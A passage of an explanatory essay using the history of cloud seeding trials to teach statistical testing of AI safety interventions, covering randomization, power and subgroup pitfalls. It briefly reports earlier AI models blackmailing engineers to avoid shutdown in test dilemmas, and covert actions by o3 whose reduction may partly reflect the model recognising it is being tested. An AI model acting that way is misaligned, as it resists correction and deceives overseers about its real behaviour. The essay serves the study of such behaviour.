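# What contested cloud seeding trials teach about testing AI safety interventions

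## Small effects in noisy outcomes: cloud seeding and AI safety

Cloud seeding is the release of particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to make more rain or snow fall. In the 1940s scientists showed in the laboratory that dry ice and silver iodide could turn cloud water to ice, and governments, water districts and power companies have seeded clouds ever since. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), counted nine American states with active programmes. After some eighty years, nobody can say with much confidence how much water seeding produces, and estimates of the extra precipitation in the studies GAO reviewed ranged from 0 to 20%.

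An AI safety intervention is a change to a model's training, data or deployment that aims to reduce harmful or deceptive behaviour. As with silver iodide in cloud seeding, it is hard to tell whether the intervention had any effect, and how large it was, when the outcome varies a good deal anyway.

### From silver iodide to snow on the ground

Cloud seeding with silver iodide relies on supercooled cloud water, which is still liquid below 0 °C. Droplets freeze much more readily when they have something to freeze onto. Pure water can stay liquid down to about −38 °C, while silver iodide can start ice formation at −4 °C, according to Hütner, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Surface reconstructions govern ice nucleation on silver iodide*. The usual explanation is that the atoms in a silver iodide crystal have almost the same hexagonal arrangement as the molecules in ice, with a mismatch of less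 than 2%, so water landing on the crystal freezes in the same pattern.

A few ice crystals among the droplets will grow fast, because air that is just saturated for liquid water is more than saturated for ice. Vapour settles on the crystals, and the droplets evaporate to replace it. Meteorologists call this the Bergeron–Findeisen mechanism, and the review *On the State of Cloud Seeding for Rain Enhancement* treats it as the basis of seeding with silver iodide. The crystals eventually become heavy enough to fall, and they reach the ground as snow, or as rain if they melt on the way. Seeding adds no water to the cloud, so it can help only where the cloud holds supercooled water that natural ice would not have brought down.

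Every step of this can fail. Smoke from a generator on the ground may never reach the cloud, or may be too thin to have an effect when it does. The cloud may already have plenty of ice. Operators can also seed too heavily. The National Academies' *Glossary* of weather modification lists this as "overseeding", in which so many particles compete for the same water that perhaps none grows large enough to fall. The wind may also carry the snow past the valley whose water users paid for it.

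These worries hardly arise for some clouds. Early experimenters dropped dry ice into flat, uniform layers of supercooled cloud and watched the droplets turn to ice where and when theory predicted. The National Academies' *Evaluation Requirements for Weather Modification* points out that they didn't need elaborate statistics, because they could repeat this as often as they liked. But the clouds that water managers care about change by the minute, mix with their neighbours, and are all different. When the National Academies' committee wrote in 2003, nobody could trace the effect of seeding all the way from the aircraft to rain on the ground. A field experiment in 2017 observed this sequence in winter clouds over mountains, though how much extra precipitation seeding produces is still disputed.

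Even the first link is less settled than eighty years of use suggest. Hütner and colleagues argue that the matching pattern alone cannot explain why silver iodide works so well, because the crystal's surface is unstable and rearranges itself. Their microscope images show that the face ending in silver atoms stays hexagonal and grows a continuous sheet of ice, while the face ending in iodine shifts to a rectangular pattern and grows only scattered clumps. They worked in a vacuum at around −170 °C, conditions very different from those in a cloud. In Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics' *The 2025 ACP Paul Crutzen Publication Award* (2026), Anna Miller of ETH Zurich says that her team's prize-winning measurements were the first to quantify silver iodide's ice-forming effect in real clouds, and that the results were puzzling at first.

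### Safety interventions and their effects

Developers can intervene at any stage of a model's life. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on text that included extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, and the models' misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied safety training using fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had, for example, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. For deployment, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to confine dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses) to modules that an operator can switch on or off.

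Some safety interventions have large effects, such as a drop from 45% to 9%. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated research system had closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect safety scores across ten kinds of failure. Effects near the top of that range are easy to see without the lessons of cloud seeding. Those lessons matter more near the bottom, and wherever a large gain on a test shrinks later. Tice and colleagues, for example, found that the effect of the extra documents persisted through the later stages of training but was weaker.

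The scores are also noisy, changing with the random seed used in training and the set of test questions. Researchers often do not know why a score changed. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to stop OpenAI's models from acting covertly. The rate of covert actions in the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also increased evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and Apollo Research concluded that this could account for part of the drop. If so, some of the improvement would disappear when the model believed it was not being tested.

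The harder cases in both fields involve a modest effect on a variable outcome through an uncertain mechanism. Researchers can manage any one of these difficulties alone. When they seeded a flat cloud layer with dry ice, the effect was large and the background steady, so they didn't need statistics to detect it. When all three difficulties occur together, researchers have little to go on except a careful comparison of treated and untreated cases.

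### The parts of a trial

Suppose a water authority wants to know whether seeding adds rain to one valley. If its pilots choose which days to seed, they will choose the promising ones, which would have been wetter anyway. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide whether a suitable day gets seeded. *The Israel 4 Cloud Seeding Experiment* (Benjamini, Givati and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which staff declared a day suitable before opening an envelope with the instruction to seed or not to seed, so their hopes for the treatment could not influence which days entered the trial.

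The experimental unit is whatever is randomly assigned to treatment or no treatment. In the valley, it is a day. Thirty rain gauges on one day still make one unit because the same storm wets them all, so the authority should average their readings first. With AI models, it is easy to make the similar mistake of counting each test question as a unit. If the intervention is a change to training, the unit is a training run, and asking one trained model ten thousand questions only measures that run very precisely.

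The null hypothesis is that the treatment has no effect. One way to test it needs almost no theory. Researchers can keep the recorded rainfall, randomly reassign the labels "seeded" and "unseeded", and recompute the gain, repeating this 10,000 times. If 400 of the shuffled trials show a gain at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.04. In general, the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By custom, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that seeding is useless, which also depends on how plausible seeding was before the trial.

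A confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose the authority estimates a gain of 9%, with an interval from −5% to +25%. The data are then compatible with no effect, but also with a gain worth a great deal of money, so a headline claiming either that seeding works or that it doesn't would be wrong.

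A trial's ability to settle the matter depends on its power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Planners commonly aim for 80%. A trial with 20% power to detect a 10% gain will miss that gain four times out of five, so a null result is very weak evidence against the gain.

Before the trial, the authority also needs to name a primary outcome, the one result by which it will judge the treatment. This might be average rainfall across the whole valley on seeded days compared with unseeded days. Otherwise, it can always look at other results, such as rainfall in the northern half of the valley, from the coldest clouds, or in the hours just after the flight. If the treatment is useless and the authority tests twenty independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The authority also needs to decide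 in advance whether to measure the change in inches or as a percentage. In GAO's example, a storm that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 inches gains 200% and one that goes from 1 to 1.2 inches gains 20%, although both gain 0.2 inches.

Benjamini and colleagues kept to one main hypothesis because correcting for several would have greatly reduced the trial's power. But the National Academies' committee worried that even a single test has low power when rainfall is so variable, and it favoured statistical models that use many measurements at once. The committee has a point about learning how clouds work. But such models give the analyst many choices, and for deciding whether to pay for seeding, a fixed primary outcome is the simpler protection against making those choices after seeing the data.

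A surrogate outcome is an easily measured result used in place of the one that matters, such as ice crystals instead of rain on the ground. Surrogates are tempting because they respond quickly and clearly. *On the State of Cloud Seeding for Rain Enhancement* reports that seeding has in some cases produced more ice crystals and less supercooled water, as theory predicts, but finds very little documentation of more rain on the ground from seeded cumulus clouds. The evidence for snow from mountain clouds is better. A treatment can also change how well the surrogate tracks the outcome. Radar covers far more ground than rain gauges, but converting its signal to rainfall depends on drop size, which the National Academies' committee noted seeding may change. The radar estimate could then rise while the rain stayed the same. Evaluation awareness raises the same worry about AI tests, since training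 could change how well a test score reflects behaviour in ordinary use.

### The double ratio

Random assignment makes the seeded and unseeded days alike on average over many trials, but in any one trial the seeded days may happen to have bigger storms. Researchers can remove natural variation from the comparison by using a control variate, which is a measurement that the treatment cannot affect. Rain in a nearby unseeded area can be used if no silver iodide drifts there, as can a computer forecast that does not account for seeding.

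The standard way to use it is the double ratio:

DR = (Rₛ / Rᵤ) / (Cₛ / Cᵤ)

Here Rₛ and Rᵤ are average rainfall in the target area on seeded and unseeded days, and Cₛ and Cᵤ are the averages of the control variate on the same days. A value of 1 means no apparent effect. Some invented numbers for the valley:

| | Seeded days | Unseeded days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the valley | 12 mm | 10 mm | 1.20 |
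| Forecast rain (control variate) | 11 mm | 10 mm | 1.10 |

The raw comparison suggests that seeding added 20%. But the forecasts, which don't take seeding into account, were already 10% higher on the seeded days. The double ratio is 1.20 / 1.10 = 1.09, a gain of about 9%. If the forecasts were always a tenth too low, the error would cancel and the result would be the same.

A control variate is only useful if it follows the target closely. Selvam, Murty and Murty, in *A New Numerical Simulation Technique for Weather Modification Experiments*, derive the approximate variance of the double ratio when there is no effect. For a trial of N days, half of them seeded, it is

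(4 / N) × (C_A² + C_B² − 2ρ C_A C_B)

where C_A and C_B are the standard deviations of the target and control measurements, each divided by its mean, and ρ is the correlation between the two. If both vary equally, with C_A = C_B = C, this becomes 8C²(1 − ρ) / N. A comparison without any control has a variance of 4C² / N. The control therefore helps only when the correlation is above 0.5, and below that it adds more noise than it removes.

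### How long a 10% effect takes to find

The following calculation illustrates how many days the authority would need, using plausible inputs. Most storms are small and a few large ones bring most of the water, so it is easier to work with the logarithm of rainfall. Suppose that daily rain has a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale. If a typical day brings 10 mm, about two-thirds of days then bring between 3.7 and 27 mm. Benjamini and colleagues report a median of 10.0 mm for their single-day units, with the middle half between 4.6 and 18.7 mm, which implies a standard deviation very close to 1 on the log scale.

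Suppose also that seeding really does add 10%. On the log scale the effect is ln 1.1, or 0.095. The rule of thumb from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, for 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

n = 16 × variance / effect²

where n is the number of units in each arm, that is, in each of the two groups. The 16 has a simple origin, which Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* sets out. The true effect has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to sit at the threshold of significance, and another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of trials to clear it. The variance of a difference between two averages contributes a factor of 2, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7.

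For the valley, n = 16 × 1 / 0.095², or about 1,760 days per arm using the unrounded effect. The two arms together need 3,520 days, which would take 88 years at 40 suitable days a year.

Benjamini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between forecast and actual rain on unseeded days. If the analysts make the best use of a control variate with that correlation, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.85², or 28% of the original. (A plain double ratio leaves 30%, by the formula above.) The requirement falls to about 490 days per arm. The forecast therefore shortens the trial by more than sixty years, but the trial still takes 24 years.

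Few sponsors will wait that long. If the authority stops after five years, with 100 days per arm and no control variate, the standard error is √(2 / 100), or 0.14 on the log scale, and a gain has to exceed about 32% to be significant. The trial then has roughly one chance in ten of detecting the true effect, and any significant gain it reports will be at least three times the true effect. Even an honest small trial can therefore report a large gain, and a second trial of the same treatment will then most likely find no significant gain.

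Planners of actual trials have arrived at numbers of the same order. A trial in southern Italy was estimated to need 303 rainy days to establish a gain of 15%. Selvam and colleagues estimated that establishing a 10% gain near Pune, India, would take at least 14 years, even with a crossover design, which randomly selects one of two areas to seed each day. Benjamini and colleagues' simulations gave about 300 units for a gain of 20%, compared with about 270 from Lehr's rule with the same control variate as above. Doubling the effect cuts the requirement to roughly a quarter, so the size of a planned trial depends heavily on how large an effect the planners hope for at the start.

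The same rule works for proportions. Detecting a fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% takes only about 60 independent test cases per arm, but detecting a fall from 13% to 11.7%, a 10% reduction, takes more than 10,000. AI researchers have an advantage over cloud seeding researchers here, because they can run 10,000 test cases on a computer without waiting for suitable weather. That advantage largely disappears if the units have to be training runs, because each one takes a great deal of computing time.

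The cloud seeding record is worth studying for AI because researchers have spent decades running trials, reanalysing them and repeating them to learn whether seeding increases rain or snowfall. AI researchers can see which results held up when trials were repeated, and how the trials that produced them differed from the others.

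## Seeding claims without a random comparison group, 1946–1983

Modern cloud seeding began at the General Electric Research Laboratory in Schenectady, New York. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, had become interested in clouds through wartime work on aircraft icing. His assistant Vincent Schaefer built a "cold box" out of a General Electric freezer and breathed into it to make small supercooled clouds. According to Invention & Technology's *Weather On Demand*, the freezer was not cold enough one day in July 1946, so Schaefer put in a block of dry ice, and the cloud turned into a miniature snowstorm. Their colleague Bernard Vonnegut then looked for a substance with ice-like crystals and found silver iodide. It was more convenient than dry ice because a generator on the ground could burn it and send the particles up as smoke.

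In November Schaefer scattered a few pounds of dry ice into a cloud layer from a small plane. Langmuir, watching through binoculars about 30 miles away, saw a faint trail of snow fall from the cloud. General Electric announced the result the next day, and Langmuir spoke of making "hundreds of millions of tons of snow". The company was nervous about lawsuits and halted the flights until it had government funding and the legal protection that came with it. The resulting programme, Project Cirrus, began in February 1947. The Army Signal Corps and the Office of Naval Research sponsored it, and the Air Force supplied planes and crews.

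That October a Cirrus crew dropped dry ice into a hurricane heading out to sea off Florida. Some hours later the hurricane turned back and struck Savannah, Georgia, and the public blamed the seeding. The Science History Institute attributes the turn to natural steering currents. The storm had already begun to turn when the crew seeded it, and a hurricane in 1906 had taken a similar path. Without the tracking data and that earlier storm, it would have been hard to show that the seeding had not caused the turn.

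### Langmuir's weekly rain

In 1949 Langmuir ran a silver iodide generator near Albuquerque, New Mexico, and a storm followed. He compared the track of the smoke with rain gauge readings across the state, found a close match, and concluded that the seeding had caused all the rain. Time's *Weather or Not* reported in 1950 that meteorologists had a simpler explanation for that July's rain, a front that had moved in from the Gulf of Mexico. The match between smoke and rain does little to show which explanation is right, because the same winds can carry both smoke and storms.

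The US Weather Bureau had meanwhile made nearly 200 seeding runs of its own and concluded that rainmaking was "of relatively little economic importance". But as Invention & Technology explains, the Bureau credited seeding with rain only if no other cloud nearby was raining at the time. Under that rule, seeding that added 10% to the rain on every naturally rainy day would have received no credit. Langmuir, who had no fair comparison either, objected that the Bureau had picked the wrong clouds and overseeded them.

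Langmuir's most ambitious experiment began in December 1949. According to Howell's *Night Versus Day Cloud Seeding in Langmuir's Periodic Experiment*, one generator near Socorro, New Mexico, ran from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. every Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and Langmuir divided the record into 28-day cycles. The schedule was clever because natural rainfall should not follow the calendar, so rain that kept in step with the generator would be hard to explain by natural causes. From February to April 1950, rain over much of the central United States showed an unusually strong seven-day cycle. *Time* reported that Langmuir found it especially in the Mississippi and Ohio Valleys, many hundreds of miles from the generator.

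A delegation from the National Academy of Sciences heard the results in October 1950 and was not convinced. Three days later Langmuir changed the schedule. For the next ten cycles he ran three generators one day a week, switching between Mondays and Fridays every eight weeks to see whether the rain would shift too. This was a much better test than the original because it required the rain to follow a deliberate change. But he switched days only four times in the 280 days, and readings from hundreds of rain gauges could not add to that number.

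The critics replied that natural causes could explain the weekly pattern. Storm systems cross the United States every few days, and in some months they will happen to arrive about a week apart. The usual way of measuring the pattern would also show some periodicity in almost any data. Howell describes fitting a seven-day wave to the daily values in a 28-day cycle and calculating the correlation between the wave and the data. Because both the height and the timing of the wave are adjusted to fit the data, even 28 independent random numbers would give a correlation of about 0.24 on average. Howell reports an average of 0.28 for the eight cycles closest to the experiment that had no regular seeding.

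Very strong seven-day rainfall cycles also appeared twice in 1952, after the weekly seeding had ended, although the cycle was weak on average over that later period. Langmuir thought that commercial seeders had strengthened the cycle when they timed their work to coincide with storms, and had weakened it at other times by seeding irregularly. Under this explanation, both strong and weak cycles were evidence of seeding, so it is hard to see what rainfall record could have counted against it.

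Wallace Howell had worked with Langmuir and run New York City's seeding campaign. When he went back to the data in the late 1970s, he found a stronger weekly cycle when the generators had run at night than when they had run by day. Scientists had suspected that sunlight deactivates silver iodide, which could explain the difference. But he had only ten cycles to compare, and he called the probabilities suggestive rather than definitive. Commercial operators had also been seeding day and night throughout. Howell concluded that the cause was still unsettled and that no supporting evidence had emerged outside this one experiment.

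### Judging commercial seeding by past rainfall

Customers were buying cloud seeding before scientists agreed on whether it worked. In early 1952, according to the U.S. Congress report *Create Committee to Evaluate Weather Experiments*, at least 60 seeding projects were under way in the United States, many sponsored by farmers' associations. These customers wanted every promising cloud seeded, particularly in a drought, so operators had no unseeded clouds to compare with and had to use past weather instead.

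New York City's campaign shows the simplest way to estimate the effect of seeding without a random comparison group. Howell seeded 36 times over the Catskill Mountains between April and December 1950, then compared the precipitation on those days with the amount expected from the previous 15 years. He estimated that seeding had added 15 billion gallons to the city's reservoirs. However, precipitation varies a great deal from year to year, and Howell had chosen which days to seed, so either could explain the apparent increase.

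A historical target-control regression deals with part of this problem. The analyst takes a period before seeding began and fits a line that predicts precipitation in the target area, T, from precipitation in a nearby control area, C:

T = a + bC

The control area's precipitation during the seeded seasons then predicts what the target would have received without seeding, and any excess over the prediction counts as the effect. This is far better than comparing the target with its own average, because the prediction rises when the whole region has a wet year. The method uses a control variate much as the double ratio does, except that the unseeded cases all come from earlier years instead of being chosen at random.

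Suppose that an analyst has 20 historical seasons and that the line typically misses by 60 mm. Over three seeded seasons it predicts an average of 500 mm, and 550 mm falls, a gain of 10%. If the control area's precipitation was about average, the standard error of the gain is

60 × √(1/3 + 1/20) = 37 mm

or about 7% of the prediction. The gain would have to reach roughly 16% to be significant. This calculation also assumes that the analyst chose the line in advance and that it still holds in the seeded years.

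Real analysts often had more freedom. At Bishop Creek in California, a power company's seeding programme reported 9% more streamflow over the three years from 1948 to 1950, significant at the 5% level. Henderson (1997), who had worked on the original analysis, recalls that the analysts considered precipitation and snow surveys before settling on annual streamflow as the most powerful measure. They also tried various combinations of control streams to the north and south, with a range of statistical techniques. Some of this was reasonable, since streamflow is less erratic than rain at a single gauge. But five candidate streams can be combined in 31 ways, and three possible outcomes make that 93 analyses, before varying the statistical technique. A p-value calculated only for the final choice is not corrected for the others.

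Disputes between rainmakers and scientists led Congress to create the Advisory Committee on Weather Control in 1953. *Statistical method of evaluating augmentation of precipitation by cloud seeding* (Thom, 1957) set out the committee's approach, and a companion report covered mountain projects. In its final report of December 1957, the committee estimated that seeding had increased precipitation by 10 to 15% in its mountain and West Coast projects. It did not find enough evidence to say that seeding worked elsewhere. The committee had many projects to draw on, and its claim was much more modest than Langmuir's.

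Statisticians were not satisfied, partly because operators chose when to seed. An operator turns on the generators when a promising storm approaches, but an analyst has to pick comparable storms from old records by some other rule, usually based on the rainfall itself. The two sets of storms may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to seeding. The control area corrects for storms that are larger everywhere, but not for storms whose winds bring more rain to the target than to the control area. Comparing whole seasons avoids most of this problem, but districts tend to hire rainmakers after a run of dry years. If those years make up much of the baseline, a return to ordinary weather will look like an effect of seeding.

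The choice of controls caused a similar problem. When several neighbouring areas could serve as the control, an analyst who had seen the results for all of them could choose one that made the seeding look effective, without intending to deceive.

The regressions could also be unstable. Brownlee (1960), in *Statistical Evaluation of Cloud Seeding Operations*, asked whether the historical relation between target and control would have held in the seeded years without seeding. A change in the usual storm track or the relocation of a rain gauge could alter it. In the example above, a 5% shift in the relation would account for half of the apparent gain. Adding more projects reduces the random error but not a bias that the projects share.

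How much this weakened the evaluations is debatable. Some statisticians held that nobody could evaluate a project without random assignment. But simulations in the early 1980s found that the regressions at worst doubled the rate of false positives, so a test at the 5% level behaved like one at the 10% level. That error is tolerable if the analyst fixed the seasons and controls beforehand. It doesn't include the effect of choosing them afterwards, so the committee's estimate of 10 to 15% is better read as a hypothesis for the randomized trials that followed than as a measurement.

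### Project Stormfury

The same problem was even harder to solve with hurricanes, because suitable ones were so rare. Project Stormfury, which the US government ran from 1962 to 1983, tried to weaken hurricanes with silver iodide. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the calm eye. Researchers expected silver iodide to freeze supercooled water in the clouds just outside this ring. Freezing releases heat, which would make those clouds grow and draw in air that had been feeding the eyewall. The old eyewall would collapse and a wider one would replace it, with slower winds, much as spinning skaters slow down when they stretch out their arms. The planners assumed that damage rises with the square of wind speed, so even a 15% drop in wind would cut damage by 28%.

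For safety, the crews could seed only storms with less than a 10% chance of approaching inhabited land within a day. They also wanted an intense storm with a well-formed eye, within range of their aircraft. Few hurricanes met all these conditions. The record below begins with Hurricane Esther, whose apparent response to seeding led to the project's founding.

| Hurricane | Day | Change in wind speed | Account given at the time |
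|---|---|---|---|
| Esther | 16 September 1961 | −10% | Silver iodide reached the eyewall |
| Esther | 17 September 1961 | None | Silver iodide missed the eyewall |
| Beulah | 23 August 1963 | None | Silver iodide fell in the wrong places |
| Beulah | 24 August 1963 | −20% | Crews hit the target and a wider eyewall formed |
| Debbie | 18 August 1969 | −31% | Storm well suited to seeding |
| Debbie | 20 August 1969 | −18% | Storm well suited to seeding |
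| Ginger | 1971 | None | Storm too diffuse |

The results from Debbie encouraged researchers to plan a much larger programme. In all, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), crews seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and the winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of those days. Researchers attributed the failures on the other four days to poor execution or unsuitable storms.

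Some of those explanations were reasonable. Dropping silver iodide outside the eyewall doesn't test the effect of seeding the eyewall, and in both Esther and Beulah the winds fell on the day the silver iodide hit the target but not on the day it missed. At face value, this is mild evidence for the hypothesis. But it rests on two storms, and nobody knows how readily the researchers would have found fault with the successful flights if the winds had held steady on those days too. With the excluded days counted, the winds fell on half of the seeded days, which means little unless we know how often they fall in similar unseeded storms.

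Researchers later saw some of the same changes in hurricanes that nobody had seeded. From the late 1970s, aircraft flew into four of these storms, Anita, David, Frederic and Allen. In Allen, in 1980, new eyewalls formed and the diameter of the eye changed, as the hypothesis predicted for a seeded storm. Meteorologists now call this an eyewall replacement cycle, and it is common in intense hurricanes. Stormfury's selection rules had therefore favoured the storms most likely to go through the change without seeding. Observers had seen earlier hints of this when they found double eyewalls in a typhoon in 1959 and in Hurricane Donna in 1960.

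The flights also undermined the proposed mechanism by showing that hurricanes contain a great deal of natural ice and very little supercooled water, so silver iodide had almost nothing to freeze. The project ended in 1983. NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* credits a 1985 paper by Willoughby, Jorgensen, Black and Rosenthal with calling the project's apparently positive results into question.

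Neither Langmuir nor the Stormfury researchers knew enough about how rain and hurricanes behave naturally to tell whether seeding had changed them. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* quotes a participant in the field who wrote in 1974 that natural processes continue during any attempt to change the weather, may add to or oppose its effect, and may be impossible to distinguish from it. Random assignment would have helped, but with so few suitable hurricanes it would have taken decades. Observing more unseeded storms first would have been quicker, and would also have revealed their lack of supercooled water. An AI developer who sees deceptive behaviour fall after a change in training also needs to know how much that behaviour varies between models trained without the change.

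### What the early seeders had seen

The early seeders had good reason to think that seeding would bring more rain, because they had watched it change clouds. Schaefer had turned a supercooled cloud to ice in a freezer and then in the sky, where dry ice cut grooves in a cloud layer that anyone could photograph. Australian meteorologists reported confirming the process within months. Even Stormfury had some success with smaller clouds. In August 1963 its crews seeded six cumulus clouds and left five alone, and five of the seeded clouds changed as expected. People who had seen such results also had good reason to resent critics who attributed every success to luck.

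The early experimenters were right that seeding could turn supercooled cloud water into ice, but they had no way of telling how much of the rain would have fallen anyway. Their confidence about the ice probably did some harm, because it made a natural storm that followed seeding look like its result. The 1957 committee's estimate may still have been about right for mountain clouds in winter. It lies within GAO's 2024 range of 0 to 20%, but that range also includes no effect.

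## The first randomized trials and the dispute over Whitetop, 1957–1979

Random assignment was the obvious answer to the statisticians' complaints, but few people tried it. By 1963, seventeen years after Schaefer's freezer experiment, American researchers had begun only 15 randomized field experiments. Eight were unfinished, and two had ended too recently for full reports. The trials were slow and expensive, and customers who believed in seeding did not want to leave half of their storms unseeded.

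In 1957, Louis Battan and his colleagues began an early trial in Arizona, seeding summer clouds over the mountains near Tucson. They grouped suitable days into pairs and randomly chose one day in each pair to seed. Pairing kept the number of seeded and unseeded days equal and spread both across the season. They found no increase in rain.

A long-running Swiss trial called Grossversuch III ("large-scale trial III") tested whether silver iodide could prevent hail. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who invented the confidence interval, and his group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied its rainfall records. They thought they saw effects on rain far from the seeding, and they looked for similar effects in data from a trial in Missouri.

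### Project Whitetop

Roscoe Braham of the University of Chicago ran the Missouri trial, Project Whitetop, in the summers of 1960 to 1964. Brownlee, the critic of historical regressions, helped design it. In *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, Braham (1979) recalls that his team wanted to avoid the statistical pitfalls of the previous decade but met new criticisms.

The experimental unit was a day. Early each morning the staff used weather balloon readings to judge whether the afternoon would bring suitable clouds. The air had to hold enough moisture, and the wind at 4,000 feet had to come from between 170° and 340°, roughly south to north-northwest. If the day qualified, they marked out a 30-mile seeding line on the upwind side of a circle with a radius of 60 miles. They waited until the line was set to open an envelope and learn whether to seed. Over five summers, 102 days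 were randomly assigned to seeding and 96 to no seeding.

On seeded days, three light aircraft burned silver iodide along the line for six hours, starting in mid-morning, so that the smoke would reach the middle of the circle as the afternoon clouds peaked. They released 2.7 kg an hour, far more than earlier experiments had used. Braham's team chose this dose after the 1957 congressional committee reported that the generators then in use were unlikely to overseed.

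The trial tested whether seeding would change the chance of rain and whether it would change the amount. A radar at the centre of the circle and 49 recording rain gauges supplied the measurements. The target area could change from hour to hour. Neyman explains in a comment on *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* that the analysts used wind measurements to estimate where the smoke was in each hour. The gauges under this plume were the target for that hour, and the rest of the circle was the control area.

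According to Braham, his team also didn't tell Wayne Decker of the University of Missouri, who processed the rain gauge data, which days were seeded until he had computed the averages for both areas.

Whitetop's weak point was its small size, about 100 days per arm, like the five-year trial in the valley example. On unseeded days the correlation between rain in the target and control areas was 0.58, just above the 0.5 at which a double ratio starts to help. If Missouri's rain varied no more than the valley's, and the analysts made the best possible use of the control area, rain would have had to increase by about 25% or decrease by about 20% for the result to be significant. Summer showers are patchier than the valley's rain, so the real thresholds were probably higher.

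### Less rain on seeded days

The seeded days had 10 to 20% less rain than the unseeded days during the six hours of seeding, and 46 to 59% less in the five hours afterwards. Radar echoes, which show where rain is falling, also covered a smaller area on the seeded days.

However, in four of the five years, the control area was also drier on seeded days. If seeded days happened to be drier across the whole region, analysts should subtract the control area's deficit, and the evidence that seeding reduced rain becomes very weak. But if silver iodide had drifted into the control area and reduced rain there too, subtracting the deficit understates the harm. Braham leaned towards the first explanation, partly because his team had drawn the plume wide enough to allow for uncertainty about where the smoke went. John Flueck, who wrote the project's main rainfall analysis, leaned towards the second.

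Braham's team then sorted the days into groups by the height of the tallest radar echo and compared the target area with the control area in each group.

| Tallest echo of the day | Apparent effect on rain | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 feet | Decrease | Little or none |
| 20,000 to 40,000 feet | Increase of 68 to 100% | Strong |
| Above 40,000 feet (85 days) | Large decrease | Very strong |

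The days with tall clouds brought most of the region's rain, so the losses on those days outweighed the gains on days with clouds of medium height. Braham attributed the losses to overseeding. Tall clouds stir the air beneath them and would have drawn in more smoke, and research flights had found that many clouds in the area already held plenty of natural ice. The losses were also larger on days with light winds, which would have left the smoke more concentrated. In the hours after seeding, the apparent effect was −92% in the lightest winds and +38% in the strongest, though the statistical support was weak.

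This account is coherent, but the team chose the groups after seeing the data. Braham himself asked statisticians how to allow for the other divisions a researcher may have considered and rejected. Physical reasoning could have explained more rain from the tall clouds just as easily, since some meteorologists expected seeding to make clouds grow taller and rain more.

Echo height was also a risky way to divide the days because seeding may have changed it. A computer model using the 6 a.m. balloon readings predicted that, without seeding, clouds on the seeded days would be about 3,000 feet lower than on the unseeded days. On radar, they were about 3,000 feet higher. Suppose seeding lifted a cloud from 38,000 to 41,000 feet without changing its rain. The day would move into the tallest group, where it would probably be one of the drier days, and the seeded average in that group would fall.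 Some of the large decrease could therefore have come from days moving between groups. Grouping the days by the morning forecast of cloud height would have been safer, since seeding could not have affected it.

### Missing rain before the seeding began

Braham's team had published the complete rainfall data, so others could reanalyse them. The Berkeley group first confirmed the overall loss. It then examined how far the loss extended, using daily rainfall from Weather Bureau stations in six rings around the centre, out to 180 miles. The group had to give up the comparison between target and control areas, because nobody had estimated the plume beyond the original circle.

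The seeded days were drier in every ring. Dawkins and Scott, in a comment on *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, estimated a 19% loss of rain over some 100,000 square miles. The result surprised them, although it was not quite statistically significant. The group took it as a sign that seeding could affect rain very far away. Meteorologists objected that they knew of no mechanism for such distant effects, especially to the west, which was normally upwind.

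The group next split the days by wind. The "E-days" were roughly those on which the wind had an easterly component at some point between the start of seeding and midnight. On these days the rings lost between 43 and 63% of their rain, while none showed a significant change on the remaining "W-days". Dawkins and Scott say the division came from Braham's own eligibility rule for wind, applied to the rest of the day, and deny that anyone searched for the category with the worst losses.

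James Hughes, a physicist at the Office of Naval Research, suggested that late-morning seeding might have spread cloud over the region, cooling the ground and weakening the afternoon storms. *Hypothetical Explanations of the Negative Apparent Effects of Cloud Seeding in the Whitetop Experiment* (Lovasich, Neyman, Scott and colleagues, 1971) tested this against the weather records. The seeded E-days turned out to be hotter and less cloudy than the unseeded ones, and had been for hours before seeding was due to start.

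They then looked at rain in the ten hours before seeding. They divided the region into eight cells, with a near and a far cell upwind, downwind, to the left and to the right. On E-days assigned to seeding, the far-upwind and far-left cells had already received much less rain, and both differences were highly significant.

Seeding at ten in the morning cannot change rain that fell at five that morning. If the treatment cannot affect an outcome, the seeded and unseeded groups should differ on it only by chance, so a large difference suggests that the groups were unlike to begin with. This matters here because a day with few storms upwind at dawn is likely to have fewer storms in the target that afternoon, whether or not anyone seeds. The Berkeley group had traced its own surprising result back to the early morning and found good reason to doubt it.

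AI researchers can make the same check with little effort when they split copies of a partly trained model into treated and untreated groups. If some runs already differ before the intervention, or if the groups later differ on a skill the intervention cannot affect, researchers should be cautious about attributing a difference in safety to the intervention.

### An unlucky draw or a faulty one

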